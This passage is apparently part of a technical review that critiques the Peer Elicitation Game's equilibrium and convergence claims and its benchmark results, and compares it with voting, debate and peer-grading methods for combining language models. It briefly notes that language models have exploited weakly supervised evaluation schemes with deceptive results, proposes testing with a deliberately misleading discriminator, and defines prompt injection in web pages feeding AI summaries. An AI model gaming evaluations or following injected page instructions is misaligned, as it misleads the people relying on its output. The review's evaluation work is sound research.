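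Feng and colleagues also have a more encouraging result, which may be the best support for the idea behind PEG. They study Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism with two labels and positively correlated signals. Each player repeatedly chooses one of four rules: report the signal honestly, reverse it, always say 1, or always say 0. If players choose according to how much each rule has earned so far, and come to favour the highest-earning rule strongly enough, they end up either both reporting honestly or both reversing their signals. Once honesty has earned well for both players, each is more likely to choose it again, which makes it earn even more.

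Some versions of multiplicative weights, a close relative of PEG's update rule, meet these conditions. But the players in this result learn a general rule from a new task each round, so they can't learn a peer's label for a particular question. If PEG worked this way, an honest discriminator would keep its original verdicts.

### One equilibrium or many

The claim of a unique equilibrium can't be true of the whole game. If every discriminator reverses its labels, each earns the same as if all were honest. If every discriminator always says "correct", all of them earn zero and no single one can change that by deviating, so that is an equilibrium too. Both cases are consistent with honesty being dominant, because dominance requires only that no other strategy do better. The definition in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* requires honesty to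 be strictly better than uninformative reporting only for a judge who believes the others are honest. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* shows that constant reporting also remains an equilibrium for judges with finer signals, at least among strategies that use a single cut-off.

On a fixed batch, there are many more equilibria. If all three discriminators give the same eight labels, none can raise its score by changing its labels, whatever they are. If both labels appear in each half, matching the peers already gives the maximum score, and if one half has only one label, every reply scores zero. There are 256 ways to label eight answers, so there are at least 256 equilibria, and only one matches the answer key.

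Labels can also form a Nash equilibrium without being unanimous. In the final labels of the batch that Chen and colleagues publish, one discriminator disagrees with the other two on three answers. If answers 1 to 4 form one half of the batch, these labels are an equilibrium, because no discriminator can earn more than zero by changing its labels while the others keep theirs.

The convergence proof avoids all this by asserting that the gradients are strictly monotone. Roughly, this means that whenever the policies are away from the equilibrium, the discriminators' combined updates point back towards it. A game with this property can have only one equilibrium, and PEG has more than one, so PEG as a whole doesn't have the property. The paper's lemma derives only the weak form, which also allows updates that bring the policies no closer to the equilibrium, and it assumes the reward is concave,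 which it isn't. The lemma also has the opposite sign from the proof. Swapping two terms would fix the sign, but the lemma still wouldn't show that the gradients are strictly monotone.

The uniqueness claim could still hold close to the truthful policy. In Kong's setting, if the peers are informative and nearly honest, any small amount of garbling lowers a judge's expected payment, so honesty is the only equilibrium nearby. The convergence claim would then mean that discriminators that start out almost honest become honest. That is reasonable to want to prove, but it assumes most of the honesty at the start.

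The consensus game also depends on its starting policy, but Jacob and colleagues include a penalty for moving away from that policy in the game they analyse, and their regret bound grows only logarithmically in T. PEG's analysis just assumes closeness to a truthful policy. Neither approach can show that the starting policy is accurate.

Part of the convergence result can be rescued. Any two discriminators get the same reward from each other, since swapping them only transposes their matrices. All three updates therefore push up the same quantity, the sum of the pairwise rewards. This makes the game a potential game, so with exact gradients and small enough steps, the policies should tend to settle at a peak of that sum. Jacob and colleagues point to the same property in the consensus game. But the sum has many peaks, including all 196 unanimous labellings in which both labels appear in each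 half. The argument could explain why the discriminators' labels stabilise, but it gives no reason to think that they stabilise at honest ones.

### Batches that pay nothing

Even when all the assumptions about honesty hold, a batch of eight often provides no information. Suppose that the discriminators are perfect and the generator is right 90% of the time. A determinant is zero unless its half of the batch contains both a correct and an incorrect answer. For four answers, the probability of this is:

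$$1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 = 1 - 0.6561 - 0.0001 = 0.3438$$

Both halves must meet this condition, which happens with probability 0.3438², or about 12%. The other 88% of batches pay exactly zero. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Generator's accuracy | Batches that pay zero | Average payment from each peer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 9.0 |
| 70% | 43% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.2 |
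| 95% | 97% | 0.3 |

PEG estimates its gradient by multiplying the sampled payment by another term, so a payment of zero leaves every label probability in the batch unchanged. Exact gradients wouldn't help, because they are also zero when perfect discriminators find only one kind of answer in either half.

These empty batches arguably do no harm to perfect discriminators, which have nothing to learn. Imperfect discriminators have room to improve, but their payments are even less informative. If each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the average payment from a peer falls from 1.2 to about 0.5, while a single payment can range from −16 to 16.

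Larger batches earn zero reward less often. With 32 answers, perfect discriminators and a generator that is right 90% of the time, about 34% of batches earn zero reward. If requests for incorrect answers made half of the generator's answers incorrect, only 23% of batches of eight would earn zero reward.

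## 2025: the benchmark results of the peer elicitation game

Even if PEG's updates don't follow from its theorems, they could still make the discriminators more accurate. Chen and colleagues tested this on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and PEG scored highest on all four. The size of the gain depends on the comparison, and on one benchmark the gain means very little.

### What PEG competed against

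Qwen2.5 generates the answers and is also one of the three discriminators. The prompts contain no worked examples. The four baselines, which also appear in the consensus game paper, are generative ranking, discriminative ranking, mutual-information ranking, and equilibrium ranking with the discriminator's policy. Each discriminator model runs each baseline independently, and then the three models vote.

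In the baselines, the models affect each other only through the final vote, while in PEG every update uses the other discriminators' labels. PEG differs from the baselines both in letting information pass between models and in using the determinant reward. Replacing only the determinant with a simple reward for agreement would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

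The two Qwen models on the panel are closely related. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B further on mathematics to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on that model. The third discriminator, listed in the results as "deepseek-LLaMA-7B", is DeepSeek LLM 7B, which DeepSeek trained from scratch with an architecture similar to LLaMA's.

### The headline scores

The main results, in percentages, are:

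| Benchmark | Generative | Discriminative | Mutual information | Consensus game | PEG | PEG's gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.19 | 84.18 | 88.61 | 88.57 | 91.78 | 3.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.01 | 70.68 | 78.03 | 77.52 | 87.01 | 8.98 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 50.75 | 59.85 | 59.66 | 70.73 | 10.75 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 9.15 | 16.29 | 16.52 | 22.54 | 4.46 |

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper but left these scores unchanged. They describe the gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU as more than 10%. The ARC-Challenge gain exceeds 10% only in relative terms, since 8.98 points is 11.5% of 78.03.

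The consensus game adds almost nothing here. It scores within about half a point of generative ranking on the first three benchmarks and 1.56 points below it on GPQA. Earlier, however, it had raised LLaMA-7B's score on ARC-Challenge by 11 points. Newer models may be less inconsistent between their two roles, which would leave the game less to fix, or the difference may come from the prompts.

### Compared with the best discriminator

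All the baseline scores are votes, and a vote can be worse than its best voter. Chen and colleagues also give each discriminator's accuracy before and after the updates:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DeepSeek LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.43 → 90.89 | 70.48 → 91.73 | 76.30 → 91.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.91 → 85.04 | 57.18 → 86.15 | 59.83 → 85.98 |
| MMLU | 62.72 → 68.19 | 42.38 → 69.04 | 46.23 → 68.71 |
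| GPQA | 16.07 → 22.77 | 15.18 → 20.09 | 17.41 → 23.66 |

Before any updates, Qwen2.5 scored 82.91% on ARC-Challenge, but the plain vote of the three discriminators scored 70.68% because the two weaker models often outvoted Qwen2.5. On its own, Qwen2.5 would have beaten every baseline on the first three benchmarks.

PEG beats the best single discriminator by 1.35 points on ARC-Easy, 4.10 on ARC-Challenge and 8.01 on MMLU, which are smaller gains than it makes over the best baseline. On GPQA it beats the discriminator by 5.13 points, slightly more than it beats the best baseline.

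These smaller gains still count in PEG's favour, because a user without an answer key couldn't be sure that Qwen2.5 was the best judge, and PEG beat it without needing to know. The gain on ARC-Challenge is also too large to be a sampling accident. The published percentages match 1,018 right answers for PEG and 970 for Qwen2.5 out of 1,170 questions. Chance differences would be largest if the two never missed the same question. They would then differ on 352 questions, and luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 (the square root of 352), but the actual gap was 48. On ARC-Easy, the same calculation gives a typical gap of about 21, and the actual gap was 32, so that result is less certain.

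Two important numbers are missing. The first is Qwen2.5's accuracy when it answers the questions by itself. A discriminator sees one proposed answer at a time, while the generator sees all the options together, so Qwen2.5 may well do better as a generator than as a discriminator. The generative baseline doesn't show whether it does, because it combines Qwen2.5's answers with those of the two DeepSeek models. If Qwen2.5 alone scored 87% on ARC-Challenge as a generator, the procedure would be no more accurate on that benchmark than asking Qwen2.5 once.

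The generator's accuracy after its own update is also missing. PEG is meant to make the generator's answers more truthful, but both sets of results are for the discriminators.

### Three judges with nearly the same score

After the updates, the three discriminators are almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and the worst falls from about 20 points to 0.84 on ARC-Easy, from 26 to 1.11 on ARC-Challenge, and from 20 to 0.85 on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gains 29 points on ARC-Challenge, while Qwen2.5 gains two.

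In Chen and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5 starts as the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks and ends as the weakest on the same three. They misdescribe this pattern, calling Qwen2.5 "the weakest model" at the start and the most accurate at the end.

They also write that the majority vote has a notable gain over any single model, but this is true only when the vote is compared with the models before the updates. The vote scores higher than the best updated discriminator by 0.05 points on ARC-Easy, 0.86 on ARC-Challenge and 1.69 on MMLU, but lower by 1.12 on GPQA. The updated discriminators probably agree on most questions, so a vote can correct few of their errors.

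The panel's large improvement is a bit surprising, because its two weaker members could outvote the best one. Differences in confidence may explain it. Suppose the updates push two discriminators equally hard towards "correct", with a gradient difference of 1 in all ten iterations. A discriminator that starts with a 40% probability of "correct" ends at 64% and changes its verdict, while one that starts at 5% ends at about 13% and doesn't. If Qwen2.5 had the most extreme probabilities, the two DeepSeek models would tend to change their verdicts first.

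Chen and colleagues don't publish the probabilities, so this is a guess. If it is right, PEG's success depends on the most confident discriminator also being the most accurate, and a confidently mistaken one would pull the others toward the wrong answer. Averaging the three models' probabilities for each answer and taking the highest would then be a much simpler way to get some of the same benefit. It also gives confident models more weight and uses the same stored numbers, without a game, but the paper doesn't include it as a baseline.

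### GPQA scores below blind guessing

Every GPQA score in both tables, including PEG's, is below the 25% that random guessing would average. This holds for all five methods and for all three discriminators, both before and after the updates.

On 448 questions, a score from random guessing typically varies by about two percentage points either way. PEG's 22.54% is therefore consistent with guessing, but the discriminative vote's 9.15% is far too low to be chance.

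The way Chen and colleagues counted votes may explain part of this. With three voters and four options, each voter can pick a different option. If such a split counts as a wrong answer, three independent guessers are right only when at least two of them happen to pick the right option:

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 \times \tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{10}{64} \approx 15.6\%$$

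The same calculation with the three discriminators' actual GPQA scores gives 7.0%, not far from 9.15%. This way of counting would also favour PEG, because more agreement among discriminators means fewer split votes.

But split votes can't explain why the individual discriminators started at only 15% to 17%. A model guessing at random should score about 25%, so something was steering these models away from the right option. The wrong options may be unusually convincing, or the test may have a fault, such as always listing the right option in a position the models rarely choose. Alibaba reported 36.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPQA with a different prompt, which makes a problem with the prompt or the scoring more likely.

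The scores are probably for chosen options, not for the labels shown in the sample batch that Chen and colleagues publish, where each discriminator calls the generator's answer "correct" or "incorrect". If the scores measured labels, a coin flip would score 50%, and reversing every label would turn the discriminative vote's 9.15% into 90.85%, which is hard to believe on questions this difficult. The paper doesn't explain how PEG gets from labels on one proposed answer to a choice among four.

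Whatever the cause, PEG's gain of 4.46 points on GPQA raises accuracy from well below chance to about chance, so it isn't evidence that the game drew out knowledge the models already had. The result also casts some doubt on the scores for the other three benchmarks, since the same code presumably produced them.

### Two complete reversals

In the published batch of eight ARC-Challenge answers, the majority vote had a net gain of only one right verdict, but all three discriminators reversed their verdicts on two of the answers.

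One of these questions asks which option scientists do not consider when they work out how closely related organisms are. The generator correctly picks "analogous structures". At first, only DeepSeek LLM labels this answer "correct". After the updates, the other two discriminators label it "correct" and DeepSeek LLM switches to "incorrect", so the majority is now right.

The other question asks for an example of a relationship between a living thing and a nonliving thing. The generator correctly answers that a tree removes a gas from the air. All three discriminators initially label this answer "incorrect" but switch to "correct" after the updates.

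This second reversal is hard to explain from the payment. There are 35 ways to split the eight answers into two halves of four. For every split, exact gradients calculated from the published starting labels push Qwen2.5 either towards "incorrect" on this answer or not at all in the first iteration, as expected when both peers also say "incorrect". The change must have come from probabilities that are not recorded in the published labels, from later iterations, or from noise in the sampled gradients.

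In this case the reversal corrected a mistake that all three discriminators shared, which a plain vote can never do. But the labels gave no indication of the right answer, so the same process could just as easily overturn a correct unanimous verdict. Chen and colleagues don't report how often each kind of reversal happens over a whole benchmark, so we can't tell which is more common.

### Batch sizes

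When Chen and colleagues raised the batch size from 4 to 15, accuracy fell slightly on every benchmark except ARC-Easy. This is strange if the determinant payment works by distinguishing informative discriminators from uninformative ones, because larger batches make the payment much more reliable and should therefore raise accuracy. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, perfect discriminators earn something in about 3% (0.18²) of batches of four, compared with 12% of batches of eight. Imperfect discriminators earn payments more often, but partly because of their mistakes.

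The result better fits the idea that the updates mainly make the discriminators agree, which doesn't require a reliable ranking. The test isn't conclusive, because changing the batch size also changes the size of each update. Chen and colleagues don't report similar tests for the learning rate or the number of iterations. These two settings could matter more than the batch size, because with ten iterations and a fixed rate, the updates may stop well before the labels stabilize.

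### The comparison with larger models

Chen and colleagues compare PEG with much larger models, as Jacob and colleagues had done for the consensus game. On MMLU, they compare it with OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 37.7% without examples in the prompt and 43.9% with five. On ARC-Challenge, they use the same LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B scores as Jacob and colleagues. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems of several models can match or surpass the gains from making a single model larger.

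Most of this lead comes from the models used in the game, not from the game itself. On ARC-Challenge, even the weakest discriminator scored 57.18% before any updates, more than either of the larger models. Qwen2.5 alone was 27 points ahead of LLaMA-65B. Between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and Qwen2.5 in 2024, developers learned to make small models far more capable.

Qwen2.5-7B itself is a more useful comparison. Alibaba reports an MMLU score of 74.2% for the base version (the model before it was tuned for chat), about 3.5 points higher than PEG's three discriminators achieved together. Alibaba's prompt included five worked examples, while Chen and colleagues included none, so the gap doesn't prove that PEG is worse than a single model. But an ordinary prompt with a few examples may do as well as the game on MMLU, or better.

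On ARC-Challenge, by contrast, Alibaba reports 63.7% for the base model, 19 points less than the chat version scored as a discriminator in PEG's experiments. Scores for two versions of one model tested under different conditions can therefore differ by far more than the game adds. Measuring the game's contribution would require testing PEG and Qwen2.5 under the same conditions.

### What the experiments left out

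In the conference abstract, Chen and colleagues claim "significant improvements in factual accuracy", but they report no significance tests, error bars or repeated runs. PEG involves several random choices, including which labels are sampled and how the program divides questions into batches and halves. Repeating the experiment would take little time, because the updates take only seconds.

All four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the experiments don't test free-form answers. They also leave out TruthfulQA, which Jacob and colleagues had used. TruthfulQA would have been a good test for PEG because the discriminators are especially likely to share the misconceptions that its questions invite. None of the four benchmarks gives credit for "I don't know", so the results can't show whether PEG makes a model less likely to state a falsehood when it could decline to answer.

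Every model in the experiments has about 7 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, so peers would have fewer to correct. The accuracy gap between Qwen2.5 and the two DeepSeek models was unusually wide, which left the weaker models a lot of room to improve. Three strong models of similar accuracy might gain much less, or might gain more if their mistakes rarely overlapped.

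Chen and colleagues also did not include a discriminator that was trying to mislead the others, even though a guarantee of honest reporting matters most when some discriminators have an incentive to lie. Qiu and colleagues note that language models have already exploited evaluation schemes that rely on weak supervision, with deceptive results. A simple test would replace one of the three discriminators with a model instructed to endorse a particular wrong answer, and measure how often the other two follow it. Since PEG's updates push each discriminator towards its peers' labels, a discriminator that confidently endorses a wrong answer might do more damage in PEG than in a plain vote, where it has only one vote in three.

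## 2025 and 2026: do peer scores beat a plain majority vote?

In the most direct test of peer scores so far, Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and combined their verdicts in several ways. A plain majority vote was more accurate than every version of Bayesian Truth Serum, the method that favours answers more common than the respondents predicted. PEG beat a plain vote in its own experiments, but on a panel with one strong judge and two weak ones. The other evidence comes from related methods and from measurements of how often models make the same mistakes.

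### A small, consistent loss

The gap between the vote and the truth serum was about one percentage point. Liu compared the methods with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the methods are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on such an item. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.0039 for two variants of the serum, and 0.0078 for both a third variant and the surprisingly popular rule.

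These values reveal how rarely the methods differed. If two methods differ on eight items and the vote is right on all eight, the exact two-sided test gives:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^8 \approx 0.0078$$

Likewise, a p-value of 0.031 fits six items and 0.0039 fits nine. So the peer scores apparently changed the result on fewer than ten of the 871 items, and made it worse each time. The differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Liu saw the same pattern on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, but a one-point difference on that set is only one or two questions.

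A loss this small would hardly matter in practice. The more important failure is that the scores never recovered a correct answer held by a minority, which is the purpose of the surprisingly popular rule. In 2019, *Machine Truth Serum* had proposed recovering such answers from machine classifiers, with algorithms supplying the forecasts that people would normally give.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) also tested the surprisingly popular rule, sampling 25 answers to each question from each of five open models. On 100 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a factual test, the models averaged 72.0% with a single answer, 73.6% with a majority vote over the 25 and 74.0% with the surprisingly popular rule. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points, so this test couldn't detect a difference as small as Liu's.

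On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the rule's pick was right 80% of the time. But reversing a majority vote would also have done well, because the models' own majorities were right on only 9% to 29% of the questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models forecast one another's answers quite accurately, and much better than they judge what is true. This is a problem for the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer whose vote share most exceeds its forecast. If the forecasts are all correct, no answer exceeds its forecast, and if they are slightly off, the gap between votes and forecasts is mostly noise.

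### Better confidence, worse verdicts

Every variant of the truth serum did, however, lower the expected calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with the vote. This error measures how far a method's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Researchers calculate it by grouping verdicts with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

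A method can reduce calibration error while getting more verdicts wrong. Suppose a majority vote assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and 80 are right, so its calibration error is 15 points. Another method assigns 90% confidence to each and 79 are right. Its error is 11 points, which is 27% lower, although it made one more mistake. Liu thinks something like this happened because the serum moved extreme confidence levels towards the middle, which corrected some overconfidence but also made a few correct verdicts wrong.

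Low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. A method that is right 80% of the time and gives every verdict 80% confidence has no calibration error, but its scores can't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

Platt scaling can also improve confidence estimates without a peer score. It fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, and *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (2024) used it to bring the calibration error of its combined error detectors below 7%. But fitting the curve requires labelled examples, so the truth serum could still be useful where there are none.

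### How often models share mistakes

Liu blames the failure partly on shared pretraining, which makes the models' errors correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

On the HELM leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

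Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raises agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only for the Hugging Face models, adds 7.6 points. Accuracy has a larger effect on HELM. If two models are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers is about 13.5 points higher.

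Some of the models' shared errors may come from the test itself. Accurate models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong option, where they are likely to agree anyway. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce shared errors, because two good models would both choose the right option and both be marked wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment with random text. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa already subtracts the agreement that comes from two models both choosing A often, so something in the strings must have led the models to the same choices.

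PEG's determinant score would have the same difficulty, because it would pay two judges who responded to noise in the same way.

### What shared errors cost a vote

The figures from Kim and colleagues describe which wrong answer two models choose. For judges that only label an answer "correct" or "incorrect", how often they are wrong together matters more, because two judges who are wrong about the same answer must have given it the same label.

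Suppose that three judges are each right 70% of the time. On a fraction c of the questions, they are either all right or all wrong, and on the rest their errors are independent. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then c, and the majority's accuracy is:

$$0.70\,c + 0.784\,(1 - c)$$

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of three judges | Accuracy of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
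| 0.25 | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.75 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three judges keep half of the gain from voting, and five correlated judges do worse than three independent ones.

Agreement on the same wrong option reduces the vote's accuracy less. Suppose that the three judges choose among four options, make errors independently and settle three-way splits at random. The vote is then right 82.6% of the time if two wrong judges agree 33% of the time, and 80.9% of the time if they agree 60% of the time, as on HELM.

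Correlated errors usually shrink the benefit of a vote without removing it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and various methods chose among them. Consensus across several models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain, from 36.7% to 56.7%, is consistent with six more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The paper attributes the gains to differences in the models' errors. This is good evidence for asking different models, but not for peer scores, because the method doesn't score the models against each other.

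### Models that grade each other's answers

Judges can also grade answers instead of voting for them. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than PEG, introduces a training-free method called LLM-PeerReview that does this. Four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer a question, and then each model grades all four answers.

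Each judge grades the answers three at a time, first in one order and then in reverse, which reduces its tendency to favour a particular position. Each judge gives every answer six grades. The program averages those six, then averages across judges, and picks the answer with the highest result.

A weighted version also estimates how reliable each judge is, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between two steps: estimating the quality of each answer from the grades and the judges' reliability, then re-estimating the judges' reliability from those qualities. It needs no answer key. The results, in percentages, were:

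| Benchmark | Best single model | Agent-Forest | Average grade | Weighted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 75.3 | 70.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.5 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 27.6 | 22.1 | 30.4 | 30.2 |

In the paper's headline comparison, LLM-PeerReview beats Smoothie-Global, another label-free way to combine models, by an average of 6.9 points, or 7.3 with weighted grades. Its average lead is 4.7 points over Qwen2.5-7B, the best single model overall, and 1.5 points over the best model on each benchmark. Even the 1.5-point gain is useful to someone without an answer key, who wouldn't know that the best model was Llama for general knowledge but Qwen2.5 for mathematics.

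The baselines don't include a plain vote on the final answers to the mathematics problems, although that would be easy to run. Agent-Forest is the closest baseline, but here it picks the response whose text is most similar to the others, so two correct solutions worded differently may not raise each other's similarity scores.

Weighting the judges added only 0.4 points on average, far less than changing how they saw the answers. On samples of 200 questions per benchmark, grading one answer at a time gave an average of 59.7%, while showing three at a time in both orders gave 66.8%. PEG's discriminators see one answer at a time, so a better prompt might help them more than a better reward.

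These gains also require a lot of computation. LLM-PeerReview needs 32 grading prompts per question, because four judges each grade four groups of three answers in two orders.

### Written reviews

*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) has small models criticise each other in writing. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different instructions, a smaller Llama, and Mistral 7B each answer the question. They then grade all the answers and list specific problems, without knowing which model wrote which answer. A "chairman" model reads the answers and reviews, then writes the final answer, so a correct minority can win if its argument persuades the chairman.

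EdgeJury scored 76.2% on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, compared with 62.8% for a single 8B model. Kumar reports that it also beat self-consistency and majority voting. Removing the reviews lowered the score by 7.6 points, which is more than half of the gain over the single model.

This suggests that models can correct some common misconceptions by reading each other's reasoning, which a determinant calculated from labels can't do. But EdgeJury makes ten model calls per question. The last call checks the finished answer claim by claim and marks a claim "consistent" if at least three of the four original answers support it and none contradicts it. Kumar notes that this check can't catch a falsehood that all four models share.

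### Debate compared with voting

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. A vote then decides the final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used five copies of the same model and counted the votes before and after the discussion, to separate its effect from that of the vote.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for one copy, for two rounds of debate in which every copy reads all the answers, and for a vote without debate.

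| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: single | Debate | Vote | Llama 3.1 8B: single | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
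| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote has the better average for both models, but much of its lead comes from the first two rows. On the other five benchmarks, debate is ahead by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen2.5 and behind by 1.4 with Llama. Debate also takes more computation, since two rounds require 15 answers instead of five. Further rounds of debate lowered the average for both models.

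Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent's belief is like having seen six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer a 60% chance. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings its count to nine against six, still 60%. Discussion can move an agent either way in any one debate, but it doesn't improve the agent's belief on average.

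This model assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments, and its conclusion follows partly from that assumption. But it matches the experiments, where the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round. EdgeJury's result suggests that explicit criticism may work differently.

Choi and colleagues also tried pulling agents towards the majority, similar to PEG's updates. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority, and in another it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen2.5 and two rounds, these changes raised the average to about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

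### When weighting judges should help

A defender of PEG could reply that these methods differ from it in important ways. Bayesian Truth Serum needs forecasts, and Liu doubts that the confidence a model states reflects coherent beliefs, while PEG's determinant score needs only labels and combines evidence from several questions. Choi and colleagues also used copies of a single model that were equally good, so there was no better judge to find, whereas PEG's panel had one.

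The last point is the strongest. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that three judges, with independent errors, are right 83%, 60% and 57% of the time. A plain majority is right only 74.5% of the time. The best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives weights of 1.59, 0.41 and 0.28. The strong judge outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote follows that judge and is right 83% of the time.

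Agreement rates can identify the strong judge without an answer key. In this example, it agrees with the other two on 57% and 55% of the answers, while they agree with each other on only 51%. If the judges are better than chance and their errors are independent given the truth, these three rates determine each judge's accuracy. But if the two weak judges share enough mistakes to agree 60% of the time, the same calculation puts the strong judge at 62% and the weak ones at 77% and 69%, so the weighting would favour the weak ones.

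Weighting seems to bring large gains only when the panel is small and the judges are very unequal. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, chose a plain vote for their panel of eleven models. They cite annotation studies in which plain voting beat Dawid and Skene's method when there were 10 to 20 fairly good judges, because the estimated weights fitted noise. However, *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's method to use models' answer probabilities, and reports better results than existing methods on three open-domain question sets, both in picking true answers and in declining to give false ones.

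But weighting doesn't fully explain PEG's results. PEG's final vote counts every discriminator equally, and the payments affect only the updates before that vote. With three discriminators and two labels, any fixed weights produce either the plain majority or the verdict of a single discriminator. PEG did better than both on ARC-Challenge. Its advantage might come from using the models' confidence, or from how the program settles three-way splits among four options.

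### The missing comparison

To find out, researchers would need to run PEG and several simpler methods on the same questions, with the same models and prompts:

| Method to compare with PEG | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone, using the same total compute | Whether the panel is worth having |
| A plain vote, with a fixed rule for splits | Whether the updates add anything to voting |
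| The average of the three models' probabilities | Whether the gain comes from confidence alone |
| A vote with weights estimated from the judges' agreement | Whether PEG does more than find the best judge |
| PEG with a simple reward for agreement | Whether the determinant matters |

Equal compute matters most for the first row. If all three discriminators judge each of four options, PEG makes 12 judging calls per question in addition to running the generator. A fair comparison would let Qwen2.5 use the same compute for written reasoning or for a vote among several solutions. Choi and colleagues found that voting among five answers raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.1% to 94.0%.

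Komiyama and colleagues use an answer key and an optimisation program to find the best weights for a group of models. Doing the same for PEG's panel would also help, because it would show the best result that fixed-weight voting could achieve. The method requires labels, so it could serve only as a benchmark in a label-free setting.

The test needs many questions because the differences may be small. One percentage point on ARC-Challenge is about 12 questions. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 5% of the questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight questions. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, one point is 140 questions and the typical gap from chance, at the same 5% rate, is about 26, so a real difference of one point would be clear.

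The researchers should also repeat the test with three equally strong models from different developers. If PEG still beat the vote, its advantage wouldn't depend on one much better judge on the panel.

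## 2026: peer scores for filtering sources and ranking models

PEG uses peer scores to change the judges' verdicts. Two methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 use peer scores mainly to decide which web pages or models to trust. They avoid PEG's copying problem because they don't move any verdict towards a peer's. Both also work on paragraphs, not just multiple-choice labels.

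### Splitting a summary into claims

In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta apply peer prediction to AI search summaries, which combine several web pages into one answer. A single page can take over such a summary, especially if it contains a prompt injection, which is text designed to make a language model follow the page's instructions. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), has four steps:

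1. To test a page, a language model drafts a summary of all the other pages and splits it into atomic claims. The page therefore can't influence the claims used to test it.
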